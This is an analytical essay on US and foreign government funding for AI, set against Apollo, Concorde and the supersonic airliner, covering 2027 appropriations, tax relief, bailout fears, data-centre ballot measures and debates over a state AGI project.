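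Republican appropriators invoke China more readily for the Moon than for AI. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $8.3 billion for Artemis so that the United States "wins the race against China to the Moon". The same summary justifies $8.8 billion for the National Science Foundation by the need to stay at the forefront of AI and other fields, without naming a rival.

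The proposed Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum is the best test of whether the threat argument can start an AI programme. The administration asked for $1.2 billion, mainly to set up AI supercomputers, and appropriators in both chambers refused. They may have objected more to the source of the money than to its purpose. It was to come from unspent funds under the 2021 infrastructure law, and the House committee also rejected a $3.5 billion transfer from that law for power plants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). The House committee still supported Genesis within the ordinary science budget, and the Senate's draft allows up to about $468 million for it across three offices, roughly two-fifths of what the administration wanted for the new office alone.

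Gil said in November that the Genesis Mission was "limited by funding". He calls it a ten-year effort that cannot succeed unless Congress adopts it. The Energy Department has not told Congress what the full mission will cost. The department's chief of staff, Carl Coe, would say only that it was "a bigger number than you can see" (FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals*). Apollo, by contrast, started with a price, although Congress could not rely on it.

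### The unfinished budget for 2027

Fiscal 2027 began in October 2026, but by 30 November none of the 12 appropriation bills had become law. The House had passed three and the Senate none, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. A stopgap law keeps agencies at existing funding levels until 11 December. Trapnell's (2026) *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* reports that Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the appropriations committee, expected another stopgap lasting until February or March. Stopgaps usually bar agencies from starting new programmes, so they hold back a new AI effort more than established research. The main dispute is over limits on the war with Iran, so the delay is weak evidence about support for AI.

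The gap between the House and the Senate matters more in the longer run. The House committee wants to cut the National Science Foundation's budget by 20%, while the Senate's draft would raise it slightly, to $8.83 billion. Democrats will control both chambers from January.

The Pentagon asked for far more than the science agencies did. Its 2027 plans include $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, about nine times the whole Genesis pledge. But it put this money in a separate $350 billion package that would go through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve certain spending by a simple majority. House appropriators called the strategy "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The Senate committee moved some of the package into its ordinary defence bill, mainly for missile defence, drones and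 munitions. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) judged in December that the full package was unlikely to advance. If it fails, the largest American request for public AI money will fail too, probably without a vote on AI.

Even a programme that wins an appropriation may now not receive all the money. *Reverse Sputnik* (Burrows 2026) reports that the National Science Foundation ended fiscal 2025 with about $700 million unspent after the administration froze or terminated 1,300 of its grants. In July 2026 members of Congress asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in delayed grants, and he said he did not know the details. Senate appropriators have responded by adding reporting requirements to their drafts. The earlier estimate of a programme's chance of surviving eight annual votes assumed that agencies would spend what Congress gave them, so it now looks slightly too high.

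### Support that needs no yearly vote

Most American government support for AI reaches companies through routes other than appropriations. This support is harder to add up, and its advocates rarely have to win a vote on it every year.

Defence contracts are the most direct source of public money for AI. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, which it justified by the need to keep an advantage over the country's adversaries. The government is buying a service, but the contracts also give the companies a large and prestigious customer.

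The following month the government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. It paid with $8.9 billion that it had already promised the company under the CHIPS Act and a related defence programme. Trump presented the deal as a good return for taxpayers, while officials also cited national security and the need to make advanced chips at home. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, compared such stakes to the practices of the Chinese Communist Party. By competing with China this way, the United States may end up copying some of the policies it complains about.

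Government loans mainly help with electricity. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, whose power Microsoft has agreed to buy. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the plant would help the country "win the AI race". The department has also offered land for data centres at four of its sites, and in July 2025 the president ordered agencies to speed up permits for large ones. Officials tied all these measures to American leadership in AI. The measures cost the Treasury little, and a company may value getting its power connection a year earlier more than a grant.

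Tax relief is probably worth much more, although it applies to every industry and its supporters mostly justified it by economic growth. A July 2025 law lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment from their taxable profits in the year they buy it. If a company spends $10 billion on AI chips, it saves $2.1 billion at the 21% corporate tax rate, all in the first year. Assume that it would otherwise have deducted the cost in five equal yearly parts, starting in the year of purchase, and saved the same total. With interest at 5%, getting the money sooner is worth about $190 million, which is more than Genesis awarded to its larger projects in October. On $300 billion of equipment, the same calculation gives a benefit of $5.7 billion, more than all the agencies together have pledged to Genesis.

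Citing the threat from China can help justify a permit or a loan, or persuade Congress to keep a tax break, even if it doesn't secure an appropriation.

### Public and private money

In 2026 Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend more than $600 billion on capital projects, mostly data centres and chips. The $5 billion pledged to Genesis is less than 1% of that. Marginal Revolution's *The Sputnik vs. DeepSeek Moment*, by the economist Alex Tabarrok, puts the research spending of the big technology companies at more than $200 billion a year, which is more than the federal government spends on all research. Much of the companies' research has nothing to do with AI, but the comparison still shows how much has changed since the 1960s. An AI programme that received NASA's peak share of federal spending, 4.4%, would cost about $300 billion today, about half of what the four companies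 planned to spend.

One condition for a sound competitive-threat argument is that private investors are unwilling to pay, but they are plainly willing to pay for frontier models. In the break-even rule, r would be very low, because a few billion dollars of public money would add little to work that investors already fund. The money might also bid up chip prices and engineers' salaries.

The case for public money is stronger for work that companies neglect. Scientists in public laboratories need computing time for problems that may never earn anything, and Gil's complaint about the government's supercomputers concerns these scientists. Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under Joe Biden, told Liu that the $293 million call was "a good thing to do" but worried about the proposed 55% cut to the National Science Foundation, which paid for research that led to modern AI. He also thinks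 that future advances may come from biologists, mathematicians and cognitive scientists. If he is right, cutting other science to pay for AI could weaken the country in the race with China, the supposed reason for the cut.

Lofgren used China to make much the same point at the hearing in July 2026, accusing the administration of strengthening China's hand while "decimating the US research enterprise". The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, warned that the Chinese Communist Party had made AI a national priority and was "spending accordingly" (IANS, *US pushes AI science race against China*, 2026). Both saw China as a threat, but that evidently didn't settle where the money should go, since Babin wanted to defend Genesis and Lofgren the grants that the administration was cutting. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank with hawkish views on China, asked for both in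 a submission to the White House, *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise* (2025).

### Why DeepSeek was not a second Sputnik

When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", and many others repeated the phrase. Tabarrok recounts that the National Science Foundation's budget tripled within a year of Sputnik. Within weeks of DeepSeek's release, the Trump administration was dismissing staff at science agencies. Congress cut civilian research funding by about 5% for 2026, according to an analysis that Burrows cites, instead of the 21% Trump had requested.

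Explanations for the cuts differ. Tabarrok contrasts the "bold competition" of the 1950s with what he sees as anxiety and retreat today, including tariffs and attacks on universities. He concedes that market-driven research might partly make up for the public cuts. The companies' money explains why few people thought the government had to build America's answer to R1, but it explains the cuts less well, because companies have little reason to pay for basic research that may take decades to become useful. Burrows, who directs a foresight programme at the Stimson Center, a think tank, argues that companies could not replace federal grants even if they wanted to.

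Burrows puts more weight on politics. He points out that the administration aimed its cuts at elite universities and at subjects it disliked, such as vaccines, environmental protection and diversity. This fits the timing, since those quarrels began before DeepSeek became famous. Sputnik had helped officials who planned to expand science, but those who took office in January 2025 planned to shrink parts of the government and loosen the rules on AI companies. A Chinese success helped them argue for looser rules more than it hindered the cuts.

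Sputnik and R1 were also different kinds of shock. A rocket that could launch Sputnik could, in time, carry a warhead to an American city. R1 was a private company's model that anyone could download, and it roughly matched an American model already on sale. Many people took it as a sign that good models could be made cheaply, which would not normally be a reason to spend more. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the country that spreads AI most effectively through its economy will win, rather than the one that makes a single breakthrough. On his view, the right response would be to train people and connect universities with industry, not to start a crash programme.

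The federal government also had less money to spare in fiscal 2025, when it ran a deficit of about $1.8 trillion, than in fiscal 1957, when it ran a surplus. But the tighter budget can't be the whole explanation, because Congress approved roughly $150 billion of extra defence money through reconciliation in 2025.

The United States seems to have responded to competition from China, but not through research budgets. *Trump sees the China threat* (Babin, 2026) argues that winning depends on "smart policy, not government control". The day after his inauguration, Trump had announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. He named China as a competitor and offered help with electricity, but no public money. DeepSeek had released its R1 model that same week, but American markets had not yet reacted to it, so the administration's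 preference for private money was not a response to DeepSeek.

Most of the difference is probably explained by private investment, which removed the need for a state programme to build frontier models, and by the administration's existing plans, which pushed the science budget down. Congress then restored most of the science budget, and China was only one of its reasons. Widder (2026), in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, concludes from 20 years of budgets that the foundation lost its standing in the executive branch while the appropriations committees "never stopped defending it". Because the committees' support goes back so far, one Chinese model is unlikely to explain much of it.

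### Britain, the European Union and Japan

Other governments give reasons for funding AI that have less to do with China. In October 2023 Britain's Conservative government announced that the University of Edinburgh would host an exascale supercomputer costing about £800 million. The Labour government elected in July 2024 shelved it within a month, along with £500 million for other AI computing, and said that its predecessors had never set aside the money. The university had already spent £31 million on a building for the machine. Unlike with Concorde, ministers had no treaty partner to compensate, so they could stop at little cost.

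British ministers changed their minds in June 2025 and promised up to £750 million for a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh. They cited economic growth, Scottish jobs and the needs of researchers. In January 2025 they had also adopted a plan to increase publicly owned AI computing capacity twentyfold by 2030, arguing that Britain should be "an AI maker, not an AI taker". The plan appeared a week before DeepSeek released R1, so the release cannot have prompted it. The wish not to depend on others is a form of the competitive-threat argument, but most of the AI companies Britain might depend on are American.

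The European Union is more open about the race. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. She rejected the idea that the United States and China had "already got ahead" and Europe was too late. She compared the centres to CERN, because researchers and companies from across Europe would share them. The plan has since grown, and the Commission expects private investors to pay much of the cost. Like ESPRIT in the 1980s, the scheme responds to two rivals, one of them an ally, but it also serves European cooperation, which would remain a purpose if either rival fell behind. The governments and companies involved have not yet faced a serious decision on whether to continue.

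Japan's computing projects once alarmed Washington, but Japan now funds AI at home and works on it with the United States. In November 2024 its government promised chips and AI at least ¥10 trillion, about $65 billion, in support by 2030. It cited economic growth and the security of its supplies, and hoped to attract several times as much private investment. Japan also takes part in the Genesis Mission. In January 2026 its national research institute, RIKEN, and the computer maker Fujitsu agreed to work on AI for science with the Energy Department's Argonne laboratory and Nvidia, the American chip designer. Sharing software and computing methods is a much smaller commitment for Japan than paying for the Super Collider would have been, and each side keeps the machines it has bought.

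## Could the objections that ended earlier programmes end state support for AI?

The American supersonic airliner lost its funding in 1971 after critics of its cost allied with critics of its noise and sonic boom. AI now has both kinds of critic, as well as people who think racing China to build it is dangerous. But Congress pays for very little of the work on frontier models, so these critics can't stop that work through an annual funding vote. They have turned instead to local building permits, pledges against future bailouts and bills to regulate AI companies.

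### Bailouts and subsidies

The airliner's critics objected to money the government was already spending, while AI's critics worry more about money it might spend later. Private investors are paying for most of the data centres, partly by borrowing. If AI earns less than they expect, the government could come under pressure to rescue them, as it rescued the banks in 2008.

On 29 October 2026 the Democrats Greg Casar of Texas and Maxine Waters of California, with 11 colleagues, introduced a House resolution against such a rescue. In a draft of the resolution, Casar (2026) argues that AI firms owe trillions of dollars, much of it raised in opaque private credit markets, and that their borrowing for data centres is several times their projected revenues. The draft calls on Congress to refuse extra money or special regulatory help to companies at risk of collapse from AI losses, and to help ordinary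 Americans instead. Senator Adam Schiff planned a similar resolution, according to Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026).

Neither resolution would bind Congress, and members find such promises hard to keep in a crisis. In 2008, for example, the House rejected a $700 billion rescue of the banks on 29 September and approved a revised version four days later.

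Some conservatives also dislike the idea of a rescue. Bolt (2026), in *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts*, urges Republicans to embrace the Democrats' position. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, argue that a bailout is already under way. They borrow the law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and loan guarantees, and covert ones, such as looser rules and tax relief. They class two measures as covert bailouts: the energy permitting law that Congress passed in December 2026 and the financial regulators' decision to exempt some data-centre debt from important requirements.

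The label "bailout" fits the debt exemption better than the permitting law, which also speeds up solar farms and pipelines and makes data centres pay more towards the electricity grid. If every rule change that helps an industry counts as a bailout, readers learn little from the word about whether taxpayers' money is at risk. Tax relief on AI equipment is a clearer example because it costs the Treasury money.

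Congress has not yet had to weigh the China argument against the fear of bailouts, because no rescue has come before it. If a large AI company were about to fail, its managers could warn that its collapse would hand the lead to China, and members would have to vote on a specific sum. A crash is therefore the event most likely to lead to a vote like the one that ended the airliner. The warning would be overstated, since a bankrupt company's data centres and models would not disappear. Another American company could buy them cheaply, and most of the loss would fall on shareholders and lenders.

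### Electricity, water and the ballot measures

On 3 November 2026 voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Other counts include different measures but are just as lopsided. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports 44 new restrictions, 21 of them in Ohio. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) cites a count for the whole year in which 46 of 47 results favoured limits.

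The measures ranged from pauses and size limits to outright bans. Kansas voters imposed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). Across all the measures, 77% of voters opposed data centres, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). An opposition group estimated that the industry and its allies had outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1.

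Campaigners complained about water and air pollution, but electricity bills seem to have mattered most. Jamil Davis, who organised voters in northern Florida, told Capital B that people brought up utility bills and data centres at almost every door. The price of a kilowatt-hour had risen by 6% in a year and 39% in five, according to *Senate passes bipartisan energy bill amid environmental concerns* (Bartlett, 2026). General inflation explains a large part of the five-year rise, so data centres are only one cause, but unlike inflation, they are something a town can vote against.

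These measures restrict private building but do not cancel any state programme, and they have delayed little construction so far. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three projects, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to bring 38 gigawatts into service by 2027. A company that one town turns away can usually try another, whereas the airliner's boom would have reached every town along its route.

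New York's ban on Concorde is a closer precedent for data-centre bans, because it also came from a local body, but a federal judge ended it. Washington has less power over local building permits than over air traffic, so data-centre bans may be harder to overturn.

Congress responded to the complaints within a month of the election. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act passed the Senate by 62 to 33 on 19 November and the House by 249 to 176 on 1 December. It shortens environmental reviews and limits lawsuits against power lines, pipelines and power plants. In *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, Blum (2026) calls it very much a data-centre bill, because lack of power is the biggest obstacle to new AI infrastructure.

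The same law directs regulators to make large data centres pay for their electricity and for the grid upgrades they need. The centres could contribute about $55 billion to transmission costs over ten years, roughly $35 billion more than under the old policy. These figures come from the office of Martin Heinrich, one of the bill's Democratic sponsors (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). The extra $3.5 billion a year is less than 1% of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend on capital projects in 2026, so the industry can easily afford it.

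The airliner's supporters could not offer a bargain like this. Its designers could reduce the noise only by adding weight, and no payment could remove the sonic boom. AI companies can compensate other electricity customers, which may separate opponents who worry about their bills from those who object to pollution or to AI itself. Most environmental groups and most House Democrats still opposed the law.

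The China argument played a modest part in this vote. When Trump signed the law on 3 December, he presented it as a way to compete with China, which he said had opened 11 nuclear power plants in four years while the United States had built one. He did not mention data centres in his remarks, according to AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*. Heinrich had defended the bill by promising that data centres would pay their fair share, and that promise probably did more than the China argument to win over the 15 Democrats who voted for it in the Senate.

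Next year's Congress may be less accommodating. Oregon's two Democratic senators, Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden, delayed the final Senate vote while pushing to ban data centres on public land, according to HeadTopics' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026). A ban could directly affect state support, because the Energy Department has offered land at four of its sites.

### Speed, distrust and the danger of racing

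In a September 2026 poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Apollo shows that a programme can survive bad polls, but few Americans cared enough about the Moon landing to change their vote over it. Feelings about AI seem stronger. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). This doesn't show which side those voters took, although the ballot measures strongly suggest it.

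Many critics also distrust the people in charge. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump that relied largely on voluntary measures. Casar's resolution notes that the White House's AI adviser had invested in at least 449 companies with ties to the industry while pushing to remove government obstacles, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*.

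In November a scandal at Nvidia turned rivalry with China into an argument against the industry. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged an affair with a former executive of a Singapore data-centre company, whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Licensing records then showed that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers. The approved buyers included Tencent and Alibaba, which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipments of its H200 chip to China. Lau and colleagues report that leaders of both parties in the House supported using the annual defence bill to limit chip exports.

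Fear of China therefore helps win votes for restricting what AI companies sell abroad, but it has been less effective as an argument for leaving them unregulated at home. In 2025 lobbyists said that a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws was important in the race with China, and advertisements warned against letting China "get the upper hand". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a larger bill. Senators wanted to protect their own states' laws, among other concerns, and the threat from China evidently did not outweigh these.

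Jay Obernolte, the Republican who warned a House hearing about the Chinese Communist Party's ambitions in AI, has since written a bill with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, to regulate frontier AI. By the start of December, he had not accepted her latest changes. Congress has not passed a law of this kind, and Trump has resisted anything he thinks would hold the industry back.

Some critics want the work to stop altogether. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities. A new group called Irreplaceable, which modelled its campaign on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, wants to halt all frontier AI development. AI executives have helped to make the critics' case, something Boeing executives are unlikely to have done with the airliner. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really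 badly" at one in four.

In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the American law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson argue that the race is a false picture, first because it has no finish line. A country that gained a lead in military AI would have to keep improving it for ever, and could secure a permanent victory only by conquering or disabling its rival. They also think leads don't last, because knowledge of AI leaks quickly. OpenAI released o1, its first model designed to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept its methods quiet. But competitors could see from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek published R1 four months later. Anthropic has also accused Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models, and of training their own models on the results.

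Arbel and Tokson think that racing would make the world less safe in two ways. It feeds the security dilemma, so believing in a race helps to create one, as when Apollo helped draw the Soviet Union into trying for the Moon. Racing also rewards developers for cutting tests short and for handing decisions to AI systems because the systems act faster than people.

Arbel and Tokson accept that some technological leads have lasted for decades, as with stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. A lead in AI might also last if self-improving systems let the leading country pull steadily further ahead. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns to prevent this, but frontier models already write much of their own code, and nobody knows how far this will go. If it did produce a lasting lead, both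 coming second and making a hasty mistake would matter more.

Arbel and Tokson's account of the danger also leaves out some of the pressure to hurry. American companies would still be under commercial pressure to compete with one another if nobody mentioned China. Arbel and Tokson think fear of liability would lead companies to take more care under ordinary competition. That seems plausible, but it depends on Congress or the courts making companies liable.

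### How large would an Apollo for AI be?

People who want a state AI project often compare it with Apollo or the Manhattan Project. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, each cost about 0.4% of gross domestic product (GDP) in its most expensive year. The two programmes averaged closer to 0.2% over their full duration.

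Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, calculated that 0.4% of GDP was about $122 billion in July 2025, which implies a GDP of $30.5 trillion. If growth and inflation have added 7% since then, GDP would now be about $32.6 trillion, and 0.4% of it would be about $130 billion. The table applies the same method to other spending.

| Spending | Share of GDP | Amount in today's economy |
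|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project or Apollo, average year | about 0.2% | $65 billion |
| Manhattan Project or Apollo, peak year | 0.4% | $130 billion |
| All of NASA, peak year | 0.8% | $260 billion |
| Capital projects of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, 2026 | more than 1.8% | more than $600 billion |
| All AI investment, 2026 | about 3% | almost $1 trillion |

The figure for NASA is lower than the $300 billion that its peak share of federal spending would give, because the government now spends a larger share of national income. The private figures are rough because the four companies also build things that have little to do with AI, and some of their projects are abroad. The last figure comes from Townhall, which does not explain how it was calculated.

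Relative to the economy, private companies are spending between four and eight times as much on AI as the government spent on Apollo at its peak. A new Apollo would add between 13% and 22% to what they already spend. The $5 billion agencies have pledged to the Genesis Mission is about 4% of an Apollo-sized budget for one year. Boeing stopped building the supersonic airliner when Congress cancelled the programme, but most of the work on frontier models would continue if Congress cancelled every federal AI research programme.

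A government could contribute the power to bring the companies' chips together, which money does not buy. Berg and Ho estimated that a national project could train a model with about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4 by the end of 2027, roughly two years ahead of the existing trend. Pooling the chips under one organisation would by itself gain about a year. They were not recommending such a project, and they assumed ample political support and left out the higher prices that a surge in demand would cause. Taking control of the chips would probably need emergency powers or a new law, so opponents would have a specific measure to vote against.

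### Should the state build AGI itself?

The best-known advocate of a state project is the commission that asked Congress for one in November 2024, but others have made the case in more detail. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) focuses more on espionage than on funding. It asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory, and that the government must get more involved because superintelligence could give whoever builds it an unmatched strategic advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*, predicting that officials would become frightened around 2026 or 2027 and that a government project to build AGI would follow.

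Officials are certainly more worried in late 2026 than they were when he wrote, but Congress has so far responded differently. Its leading AI proposals would test, audit or restrict companies. The essay *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* compares AI with electricity, aerospace and the internet. One reader replied that nuclear weapons are a better comparison, because governments can control the hardest step. For a bomb that step is enriching uranium, and for AI it might be obtaining enough advanced chips. This is a reasonable point about chips, but the state can control them without building the models itself, as it would under the export limits now before Congress.

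Arbel and Tokson also think that the companies' security is often too weak to keep out Chinese spies. They draw the opposite conclusion, because the faster America advances, the more there is to steal. A secure state project might slow the theft, but it could not easily hide which methods worked, as the release of o1 showed. To do that, it would also have to keep its best models secret, and would then lose most of their economic benefit.

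Others want the government to work openly with companies. Matt Chessen of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and Craig Martell, a former head of AI at the Pentagon, make this case in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). They argue that a secret military programme like the Manhattan Project would make the public suspicious and push China into a contest to build power stations and data centres, which it is good at. They prefer an open, civilian programme modelled on Apollo. It would spread AI through the economy, develop civilian applications, fund research that companies neglect, improve safety, collect data, build power stations and conduct diplomacy with China.

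This plan addresses some of the objections to AI, since it offers benefits to more people and funds safety. But it doesn't much resemble Apollo, which had one goal and one customer, the government. The Congressional Research Service contrasts Apollo with federal research on energy technology, which had to provide varied sources of energy, make commercial sense and protect the environment at the same time. Energy research received $118 billion over 35 years (in 2008 dollars), more than Apollo's $98 billion, but never more than about 0.1% of GDP in a year. Its budget fell steadily in the 1980s as oil became cheaper. A programme with seven aims would probably have a similar history. It would be hard to finish, and so hard to cancel outright, but Congress would be unlikely to fund it on Apollo's scale.

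### How close is the comparison with the airliner?

The main difference between AI and the supersonic airliner is that AI has customers. Anthropic alone took in $16.3 billion in half a year, according to Bolt. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has also ordered the integration of AI into a range of military systems, whereas the military case for the airliner was weak. Critics could argue that the airliner would never make money. With AI, they can argue that companies are building too many data centres, but not that nobody will buy what those companies produce.

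China is also a more credible rival than Concorde was, since the best Chinese models are only some months behind the best American ones. This supports the claim that China can succeed, but it also limits what an American programme could achieve. If a lead lasts only a few months, public funding would keep the United States ahead for only that long, unless the spending were large enough to widen the lead.

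Competition in AI has no fixed end point, so it can last as long as politicians want it to. Apollo lost its best argument for more money once Armstrong had walked on the Moon, and nothing comparable can happen in AI while both countries keep releasing better models. American supercomputer programmes have kept their funding for decades, even as their foreign rivals changed. However, no AI programme has a public deadline like the one that protected the Moon landing from budget cuts.

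The similarities are mostly political. The White House plan for AI compares the contest with the space race, and Trump has promised to make America the "AI capital of the world", a promise of prestige as much as profit. Critics of the airliner disliked paying for rich people to travel faster, much as critics of AI dislike helping billionaires. This complaint may be weaker against AI, because few Americans would have flown on the airliner, while many already use a chatbot for free. But residents whose electricity bills have gone up might not think free chatbots make up for it.

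Secrecy has been a problem for both the airliner and AI. The Nixon administration released Garwin's critical review of the airliner only after Congress had voted. The chip licences are a similar case, since the administration that approved sales to Chinese companies was publicly citing the race with China at the same time. But the licensing records appeared while Congress was still deciding what to do about chip exports.

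Harm to local people has probably had opposite effects on members of Congress in the cases of the supersonic airliner and AI. The sonic boom threatened people in every state the aircraft might cross, so a senator could protect his own voters only by opposing the whole programme. A senator who objects to data centres at home can help keep them out and still vote for AI research, defence contracts and tax relief. Opposition on the scale of November's could therefore move data centres around the country for years before it changed federal policy, unless voters began to punish members for supporting AI at all. Ohio's Senate race may have been an early example of this. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, called his Republican opponent "the face of data centers" and won by five points in a state that had voted for Trump three times, though other issues also influenced the result.

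### Have countries given up useful technologies before?

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on the law and governance of AI, argues that people underestimate how often objections have ended state support for a technology. His *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists technologies that governments delayed or abandoned, although many people at the time thought their development was inevitable. They include most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states have considered or begun, weapons that spread radioactive dust, attempts to control the weather in war, nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet version of the internet, and Strategic Computing, the American AI programme of the 1980s.

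He thinks the true number is higher. People remember the weapons that states built, but a weapon that was never built leaves only a few papers in an archive. People also tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked.

Sceptics can reply that many of these technologies were poor investments. The nuclear-powered bomber had become unnecessary and Strategic Computing had disappointed DARPA, so neither ended out of caution. Radioactive dust was a slow and clumsy weapon compared with a nuclear bomb. If most of Maas's cases are like this, they show that governments can recognise a bad investment, which is a much weaker reason to hope that they would give up a technology that works.

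Maas accepts that cost or doubts about feasibility explain some of his cases, but says that treaties, public pressure or concern about risk mattered in a few. The nuclear weapons programmes are his best evidence, because the weapons undoubtedly worked. However, the United States and the Soviet Union both kept theirs. The American supersonic airliner also gives him some support, because its poor economics did not stop it until environmentalists campaigned against it. A government may therefore keep funding a bad investment until there is organised opposition to it.

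Maas doubted in 2022 that AI would be easy to restrain. He thought earlier technologies had been easier to restrain because they took a long time to build and earned nothing along the way, because a single institution controlled them, or because the public disliked them, and he judged all three conditions absent or weaker for AI. Public dislike of AI now looks much stronger, after the polls and ballot measures of 2026. The other two conditions still do not favour restraint, since AI companies can sell each new model while they build the next, and several companies in at least two countries are doing so. If a government cancelled its own research programmes, almost all of this work would go on, so to stop it the government would have to regulate the companies, cut off their chips or reach an agreement with China.
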